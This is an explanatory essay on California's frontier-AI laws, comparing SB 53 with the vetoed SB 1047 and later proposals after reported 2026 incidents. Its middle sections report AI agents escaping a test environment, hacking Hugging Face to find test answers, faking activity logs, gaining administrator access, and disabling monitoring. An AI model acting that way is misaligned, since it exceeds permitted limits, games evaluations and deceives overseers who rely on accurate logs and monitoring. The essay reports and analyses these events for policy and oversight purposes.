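Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
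- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last kind excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. It is the only kind a developer must report before anyone is harmed.

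Under SB 53, a developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to tell California until someone is killed or injured as a result, even if the thief is a foreign government and the model is the most capable in the world. SB 1047 would have required a report before anyone was hurt. The July version of SB 53 went further and counted any theft of weights as a reportable incident. It also counted a loss of control that damaged property, but the final text counts one only if it causes death or injury.

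According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, a developer would have to tell law enforcement immediately if, for example, it discovered that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon. On a literal reading, the final definition of a reportable incident doesn't cover this until the weapon has harmed someone. A sensible company would report the discovery anyway, but the law was supposed to matter most for companies that might not.

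### What developers have to publish

A large developer's safety framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and justify the change.

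Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to get in touch. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that leading companies already publish with new models.

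Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These assessments are confidential, although the July version of the bill would have made them public.

The July version required a developer's protocol to describe its procedures "in specific detail". The final text dropped those words, but it added a duty to comply with the framework to the existing duties to write, implement and publish it. These changes made it easier for developers to keep their promises vague, but gave the state a clearer power to punish them for breaking those promises.

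### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and very large fine-tuning runs; also operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, plus other grave harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind |
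| Main duties | Take reasonable care; write and follow a protocol; test before use or release; withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No requirement |
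| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Liability | A duty of care that the attorney general can enforce through damages and court orders | No new duty of care; existing law still applies |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

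SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. A large developer that ignores its own framework without hurting or endangering anyone can owe $1 million, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed only a court order.

Under SB 53, a company may release a model it considers dangerous if its own framework allows this and its report is honest. The July version would at least have made the company explain such a decision in public. SB 53 poses almost no threat to open-weight models because publishing weights requires the same documents as any other release. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains a shutdown rule like SB 1047's.

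### The argument for disclosure

The argument for this kind of law starts from Anthropic's warning in 2024 that a state writing detailed safety rules would probably get some of them wrong. If companies write the rules, they can change them as they learn. Publishing the rules lets researchers, customers and rivals compare them and complain about weak ones. The duty to follow its own rules stops a company from quietly abandoning a promise when it becomes expensive. Incident reports show the legislature where it needs to do more.

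Bommasani and colleagues had called this "trust but verify" in the expert report that followed the veto. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, Ziosi and 12 other contributing writers (2026) describe SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and consider it a "critical first step" but not the final one. The writers are well informed but not detached. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the group behind the 2025 report, now works at Anthropic, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who attacked SB 1047 in its first week, served on the guide's advisory group and has since joined OpenAI.

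Support for disclosure extends to people who dislike regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for prescriptive rules.

Anthropic added an argument about competition in its letter supporting the bill, which the Assembly committee quotes. Companies that publish safety frameworks voluntarily may cut back as competition increases, because testing takes time and a rival that skips it can release first. A law that binds all large developers reduces that temptation, but only for promises that every company has made. If one company's framework requires a month of testing and another's requires a week, both can obey the law while the first still spends three more weeks on testing.

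SB 53 can reward vagueness. A company can be penalized for breaking its promises, and a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to delay any model that fails a named test. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's two safeguards against this, the required level of detail and the duty of reasonable care. Ziosi lists the proper level of detail among the questions that California still has to settle.

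SB 53 also leaves out the shared liability for weak frameworks that Anthropic had proposed in 2024. Injured people keep their ordinary negligence claims, as they would have under SB 1047. In the Act's findings, the legislature states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". That phrase creates no duty, but a plaintiff's lawyer would quote it in a negligence suit.

The fines are too small to deter much by themselves, so the Act has to rely mostly on the threat of embarrassment. The smallest company they apply to earns $1 million in under 18 hours. Suppose a developer has promised two weeks of testing before each release, and a new model will bring in $5 million a week. Skipping the tests gains it $10 million in earlier sales and risks a $1 million fine. The Act doesn't say how to count violations, however, so a court might find several in one episode, and the company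 could also lose customers because of a public suit.

### How the bill passed

SB 53 began in 2025 as a small bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. Three weeks after the expert report came out, Senator Scott Wiener added the duties on developers. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented them as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. The Carnegie Endowment saw the focus on transparency in SB 53 and similar bills in other states as partly a response to the fight over SB 1047.

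The bill became stricter for a few weeks. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual outside audits in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), starting in 2030 so that the young auditing industry had time to grow. It also proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down the models under their control, without requiring them to have that ability. The same amendments introduced the bill's first revenue threshold, $100 million.

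The early September amendments removed the audits, raised the revenue limit to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered. The final text doesn't mention shutdown. The committee wrote that the amendments addressed opponents' concerns, but it is less clear who asked for which change. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

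Anthropic was the first leading developer to endorse the bill. In its letter, it praised disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and in August it urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to the European Union's code of practice or to safety testing with the federal government. The final law partly met this request by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the signed law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz still objected to any state law on how companies develop AI and expected startups to suffer, although this law would have little effect on a startup with less than $500 million in revenue.

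The leaders of the governor's expert group gave the Act a measured endorsement, saying it "moves us towards" their principles (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Their report had favoured outside evaluation and broad whistleblower protection, but by then the bill had lost much of both.

### Whistleblowers

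Early drafts protected all employees and contractors. The final Act gives its special protections only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Outside testers and auditors, whom companies hire to look for dangers, lost protection as a result, as the Assembly committee pointed out.

Those who qualify get strong rights. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. If they show that their reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, as SB 1047 would have required.

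To be protected as a whistleblower under SB 53, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Neither condition requires anyone to have been hurt, and an employee who is reasonably mistaken is still protected. San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, overstated the problem when it reported that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. So did Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, who told the newsroom that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". The article relied on the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly does require harm, but the Act uses that definition only to decide which employees it covers.

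The criticism that SB 53's whistleblower protections cover too few employees is much stronger. An engineer outside the safety team who learns that the company has broken its framework can rely on an older state law that protects employees who report illegal conduct. If the same engineer reports a danger that breaks no law, neither that law nor SB 53 clearly protects them. Because companies write their own frameworks, plenty of dangerous conduct may be lawful.

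Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrowing. Gandhi told the newsroom that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies wanted to keep their trade secrets. But the Act protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not leaks to the press, and it exempts the reports that reach the state from public records requests. Adding contractors would therefore have put few secrets at risk.

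### Objections from industry

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected that SB 53 applies based on a developer's size instead of a model's danger. They cited DeepSeek and the expert group's warning against general thresholds based on company size. They were right that the law can miss dangerous models from small developers, but covering those developers would have drawn the complaint the Chamber made about SB 1047, that the state was threatening startups with fines. SB 53 also avoids the worst form of the problem, because revenue alone never brings a company under the law.

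The groups also called a $1 million penalty excessive for a "possible paperwork error" and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty applied. The Act already bases the amount on the severity of the violation and excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Their argument about deadlines was stronger, since a company may not understand an incident after 15 days. The Act addresses this by requiring only "a short and plain statement" and letting the company amend it later.

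The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warned that transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and impose heavy compliance burdens. Developers can redact both kinds of information if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, the Act gives the state no right to read the full text on request, though the attorney general could probably get it in a lawsuit. On the compliance burden, Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

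### The first year

Because of that overlap, the Act changed the legal force of companies' safety documents more than their contents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft all had safety frameworks before the bill passed. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate one for the new law. This Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

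The first prominent allegation of a violation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Fortune reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that, under the framework, this rating required safeguards to stop the model from acting against OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

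Whoever was right, the dispute exposed a weakness in the law's design, which lets a company write its own rule and then explain afterwards what the rule meant. A court need not accept that explanation, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so the Midas Project could do no more than publish its complaint.

The public can't yet judge how well incident reporting works. Reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary, which will omit company names, until January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at the same time. A count of zero could mean either that no serious incidents occurred or that the law's definition excluded those that did.

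There is already some evidence that the definition misses too much. Ziosi notes that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and concludes that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. As Pho reported, the Act did not cover OpenAI's 2026 hack.

Verification is also weak. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, complains that companies write the disclosures themselves and that their risk reports consistently underestimate threats. The state can do little to test that claim, because the Act doesn't require audits or give any agency the power to inspect. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, one creating a voluntary system of approved auditors and the other a register that opens in 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. The legislature had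 removed compulsory outside oversight from SB 53 shortly before Newsom signed it. Fourteen months later, in November 2026, he proposed making such oversight compulsory, Rubio-Licht reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026).

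## The 2026 hacking incidents and the return of the rejected provisions

Newsom's proposal followed a summer in which AI companies repeatedly lost control of models they were testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its unreleased models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Hundreds of them left the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they were looking for the answers to the test.

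OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI maintains that it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. The company announced the incident on 21 July.

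Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own agents had entered outside organisations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier incident involving a German website in May. By November OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and developers must report any event that fits one of them.

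Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI has described agents going beyond their intended boundaries but no theft of weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

*Harm from a catastrophic risk.* The agents' conduct closely matches the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither OpenAI nor the state has alleged harm near that scale from the Hugging Face attack.

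*Loss of control* describes what happened most plainly, but it too counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the July 2025 wording, which also counted property damage, the state could have argued that a break-in at a company's servers was enough.

A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like this kind of deception.

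The state's better answer on deception is that it did not show a higher risk of a disaster on the Act's scale. A court could disagree, since agents that hide their activity while attacking an outside company have shown two of the abilities the Act treats as dangerous. The state could also argue that the agents were taking part in an evaluation, and that the Act excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. But OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking, not to find out whether the agents would falsify their logs, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

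Snow's position is therefore sound for most of the definition but doubtful for the part about deception. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the legislature never meant companies to report every security breach that involves AI, which is true but does not explain why this one fell outside the law.

A later discovery fits the deception clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Because the agents were already at work inside the company, the exclusion for evaluations would be much harder to invoke. The public can't check whether the company filed a report, because the Act keeps such reports confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's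 privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The same facts under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied only if the models exceeded both its compute and cost limits. OpenAI has not published the compute or cost of its newest models, but they probably exceeded both limits.

Under the final text of SB 1047, an event could count as a safety incident without injuring anyone. The definition covered a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, which matches OpenAI's own account of the attack. It also covered a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which includes a test environment that hundreds of agents can leave.

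The event also had to have "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, such as $500 million in damage from a model acting with little human oversight. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in only revealed an existing danger and did not increase it. That argument is probably wrong, because a serious accident was more likely while the agents were loose on the internet and attacking another company than if they had stayed in the test environment. A developer that relied on this argument to stay silent would have taken a considerable legal risk.

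The attack took about 60 hours, so OpenAI could have met the 72-hour deadline after it was over, even if the company had noticed it in the first minute. The 72 hours would also have begun if a developer had good reason to believe an incident had happened, which might have mattered more. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity was serious enough to count as an incident, the state could have learned of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

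SB 1047's pre-release duties fit these facts less well than its reporting rule. Those duties did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, because otherwise no company could have run the tests needed for the required assessment. OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test. The attorney general would therefore have had to show that the evaluation was not reasonable, perhaps because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in what the state's complaint calls "a flawed and exploitable testing environment".

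The duties that began before training would have applied in any case. But most of the protections the bill named were meant to keep people from gaining access to a model rather than to keep the model from escaping. A careful protocol for a model with strong hacking skills would surely also have covered containment, but the bill left the details to the developer.

### Whether the earlier bill would have served better

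Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right that the bill would have required reporting the incident, but it is much harder to tell whether it would have prevented the attack.

Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors and is now general counsel of another, Encode, argued that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. An auditor who examined OpenAI's test environment might have found its weaknesses. But the bill's yearly audits would not have started until 2026, so the first one might not have been finished by July.

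A shutdown capability would have stopped the attack only if someone had known to use it. OpenAI could presumably have switched off its own servers, but by its own account it did not know what the agents were doing. Better monitoring was the precaution most likely to have helped, but neither bill set specific rules for monitoring models during tests. SB 53 does require large developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight, and that requirement had been in force for six months when the agents escaped.

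This also weakens the argument that SB 1047 would have worked by giving legal force to companies' promises, because SB 53 had already done so. SB 1047 would have added the duty of reasonable care, the auditors and larger penalties. If OpenAI had spent $500 million on computing to train the model, and a court had found that a violation damaged Hugging Face's property, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $50 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Nobody knows whether the larger penalty would have made the company build a safer test environment.

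SB 1047 would have made the clearest difference after the attack. The public knows what it does about the incident because OpenAI chose to publish an account and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. OpenAI limited their inquiry to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The groups agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how it had investigated and repaired the problem. Under SB 1047, OpenAI could not have set such terms for its yearly auditor, and the attorney general could have obtained the full safety protocol.

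A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That seems about right for audits, which would have started in 2026 under the bill, whereas an ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. The gain would have been only one year for published safety documents, which SB 53 has required since January 2026.

The estimate assumes that SB 1047 would have survived, but companies might have challenged it in court, and legislators might have weakened it before 2026. The incident also does not show whether the bill would have done more good than harm. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blames for the incident. Such an institute might address the cause more directly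 than a general duty of care, but Congress has not created one.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require both monitoring for serious incidents and stronger security throughout development.

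OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would clearly have covered the Hugging Face incident, and the word "could" means it would also cover failed attempts. But it would not cover an agent that vandalised a public website without touching anything confidential, or an attack on the developer itself. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI's agents carried out one such attack, gaining administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The proposed security rules might help prevent an attack like this, but the state would not necessarily hear about it if it happened.

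The request also shifts attention away from the main gap in SB 53, which is the injury requirement in its loss-of-control clause. That clause did not cover the Hugging Face attack because nobody was injured. Except for tests that provoke deception, the Act's definition of an incident does not depend on whether a model is still under evaluation. Removing the injury requirement would therefore do more to bring similar events within the law than adding the words "training or evaluation".

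OpenAI may gain commercially from stricter rules. It reported that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who pointed out that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. The size of any advantage depends on where legislators put the new monitoring duty. SB 53's framework rules bind only large developers, which can afford some monitoring. If legislators attached the duty to the incident rules instead, it would also bind the hypothetical company with a $150 million model.

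### Independent verification and the governor's order

In September, Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. It creates a voluntary system for certifying independent verification organisations, bodies with enough technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies.

Newsom then issued the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verification organisation, and until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider whether four ideas were feasible and likely to work:

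- placing verification organisations inside large frontier developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already produce;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control, such as the recent ones.

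The order bound only state agencies, not companies. Its significance was political, because Newsom was asking how to bring back audits and a shutdown requirement two years after vetoing a bill that contained both. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported that he had also raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

The order relied as much as SB 53 does on private parties to decide which standards are adequate. Outsiders would have checked companies' documents against standards that a verification organisation considered adequate. This is better than letting companies judge themselves, but a lenient verifier could attract customers by accepting weak standards. Certifying verifiers reduces that risk only if the state is willing to withdraw certification from lenient ones.

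### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court without waiting for new legislation. In August, a coalition of 15 states had demanded more openness from the company about the hack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The California complaint cites two older laws at the top, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring. The Civil Code's public nuisance provision lets officials act against something that harms or endangers the community. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

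The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53, breaking them would violate that Act too, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The older laws, however, let the state challenge the conduct itself, whatever OpenAI had written in its framework. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which would come to only $200,000 for 80 losses of control but far more if a court counted each customer the company had misled.

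Both claims face difficulties. The state must prove that OpenAI's assurances were misleading when the company made them. For the nuisance claim, it must show a danger to the public and not just an injury to Hugging Face, which could sue for itself. The state argues in its complaint that the next escape could put almost any product connected to the internet at risk. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

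The suit partly supports the 2024 argument that existing law already dealt with careless developers, because the state could sue without SB 1047 and without waiting for a catastrophe. But the state sued four months after the attack, and it alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the state's account is correct, the state needed SB 1047's audit reports and access to unredacted protocols more than it needed another ground for suing.

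### Which provisions came back

Two days after Bonta sued, Governor Newsom released the agency's recommendations. Four outside experts had advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The table compares the proposals with the bill he had vetoed.

| Provision | SB 1047 | November 2026 recommendations | Status |
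|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment | Returned and extended |
| Shutdown capability | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | Companies need verified protocols for containing risks and shutting models down | Returned, with outside verification |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for events that raise the risk of critical harm | Wider reporting than under SB 53 | Returned; details for the legislature |
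| State-ordered shutdown | Only through a court order | State can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Goes beyond SB 1047 |
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own protocol, with a duty of reasonable care | State sets baseline standards | Goes beyond SB 1047 |
| Recursive self-improvement | No specific rule | State can cap its development and use | Goes beyond SB 1047 |

The governor's summary omits several controversial parts of SB 1047, including the duty of reasonable care, penalties based on training costs, and customer checks by operators of computing clusters. Newsom revived the bill's supervision methods more fully than its liability rules.

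A wider reporting requirement will need to define carefully which incidents count. A law that covered every loss of control could have produced more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone, and the governor's first expert group had warned in 2025 that trivial reports might bury important ones. The law could require developers to report promptly when an agent reaches an outside system and to list other losses of control periodically.

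The power to order a shutdown would remove the delay of going to court. A judge would no longer decide beforehand whether the danger justified stopping a product that thousands of businesses might depend on, so the definition of an emergency would matter a great deal. The power would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, because the attack ended before either OpenAI or the state knew of it. It might help with longer incidents, since some agents had worked undetected for months, according to the September order.

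Caps on recursive self-improvement would be a new kind of rule for California. The Carnegie guide by Ziosi and others had also named recursive self-improvement, which it described as AI fully automating AI research, as a problem that SB 53 leaves open. The governor's office describes it as a model designing its successor "without human input". Read strictly, that definition would exempt a laboratory in which AI did nearly all the work and a person approved the result. An effective cap would have to be based on how much of the research AI does, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

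### Whether the standards would cover all AI developers

The governor's announcement promises "baseline standards for all AI developers". SB 1047 and SB 53 were both written to cover very few developers, so if the standards did apply to all developers, they would end the targeted approach.

The announcement can also be read more narrowly. It says the oversight is for "powerful AI models", and the order behind it referred to frontier models and large frontier developers. The recommendation also contrasts standards set by the state with those companies set for themselves. "All" may therefore mean that every company already under SB 53 would follow the same rules instead of its own framework. But the governor's summary does not define an AI company or mention a minimum for compute, training cost or revenue, and it uses the same broad language for mandatory outside testing.

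On the literal reading, the startup with an $8 million model would need independent tests during training and again before release. If the tests cost $1 million a year, they would equal an eighth of its training budget. The startup that uses another company's model to process insurance claims might also be covered, depending on whether building a product on a model makes a company an AI developer. Most of the mistaken predictions about how SB 1047 would affect startups would be reasonable predictions about a law like this.

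One advantage of broad coverage is that it would reach efficient models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which neither earlier text covers. This would answer Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. A two-stage law could set a low compute threshold and then require short tests for dangerous abilities. That could get much of the same benefit without placing every developer under continuous oversight.

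Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so others will write the definition. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced the first bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects one of them, AB 1, to build on SB 53.

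## Does a narrow rule lead to a general slowdown?

On 7 December 2026, a California state senator introduced SB 27, a bill that would let a state agency limit how much computing power the leading AI laboratories use for research and how fast their models improve. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had warned that a narrow safety law would lead to broad control, while its supporters had promised that the law would stay narrow. SB 27 supports the opponents' warning only if the earlier rules helped bring it about.

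### The argument for expansion

The opponents' argument joins claims that several writers made separately:

1. A narrow rule sets a precedent. Once a state may tell a software company how to develop one kind of program, later disputes are only about where to draw the line.
2. The rule creates an agency and a constituency. Officials, auditors and campaign groups come to depend on it and ask for more.
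3. The definitions widen, because changing a number in an existing law is easier than passing a new one.
4. Investors and researchers expect all this and retreat in advance.

Conclusion: control aimed at a few developers ends as broad control, and technological progress slows.

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, made the general case long before SB 1047. *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argued that laws built around worst-case scenarios prevent the best ones, so experiments should be legal by default. Marc Andreessen, whose firm fought the bill, drew on history in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology must be shown safe first, for depriving the world of abundant nuclear power. Dean Ball's warnings about captured regulators belong to the second step. Anjney Midha's prediction that cheaper computing would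 bring small companies under the bill is a version of the third step in which nobody has to amend the law.

The law professor Eugene Volokh showed in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that one law can sometimes lead to a stricter one, though people often dismiss such arguments. One of his examples is a gun register, which makes later confiscation easier because the state already knows where the guns are. SB 53 did something similar on a small scale by giving California a legal definition of a frontier developer and an office that receives incident reports, both of which a stricter law can reuse.

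The argument depends on all four steps happening. If each had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 0.7^4, or about 24%. A critic can fairly answer that a 24% chance of a very large loss is worth avoiding, and that investors may pull back because they expect wider rules, even if those rules never arrive. But the conclusion also requires a fifth step, that slower AI would slow technology in general, and critics usually leave it out.

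### The replies

Defenders of SB 1047 could point to its $100 million limit, which no agency could lower. SB 53 likewise leaves its definitions to the legislature. This helps answer the fear that a regulator would broaden the rules, but it does little to answer the fear that legislators would, since they can change any number they wrote.

Anthropic argued in 2024 that a careful early law protects against a careless one after a disaster. This protection depends on the early law being good enough to count as having acted, which became hard to claim because SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack.

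The history of one technology may also be a poor guide to another. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily steer a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what needs steering. By the time it knows, the technology has become hard to change. Ziosi and others describe the same dilemma for AI in the Carnegie guide.

The harm from an early mistake depends on who bears it. A website in 1995 cost little to start, and thousands of people improved the web by trying things in public, so a licence for websites would have stopped most of them. A nuclear plant costs billions, and every year of delay adds interest. Frontier models are like nuclear plants in that they are expensive and few companies build them, but like the web in that many people use them. A rule about training therefore directly affects few companies, but everyone who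 would have used the resulting models loses something if the rule is bad. Andreessen's nuclear example supports the critics more than Thierer's general principle does, because it concerns an industry that was already large and concentrated when the rules tightened.

### AB 1: evaluators inside the laboratories

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1, the mildest of the three main bills. It would rename SB 53 the ASSURE Act and make it much stricter. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The bill would also widen the definition of an incident to cover events like those of the summer.

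The largest developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. The state would assign them, so a company could not choose lenient ones. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports, could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about it.

AB 1 would change both of SB 53's thresholds to cover more models and companies. Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, puts its model-size threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current one. The strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, instead of those with more than $500 million in revenue.

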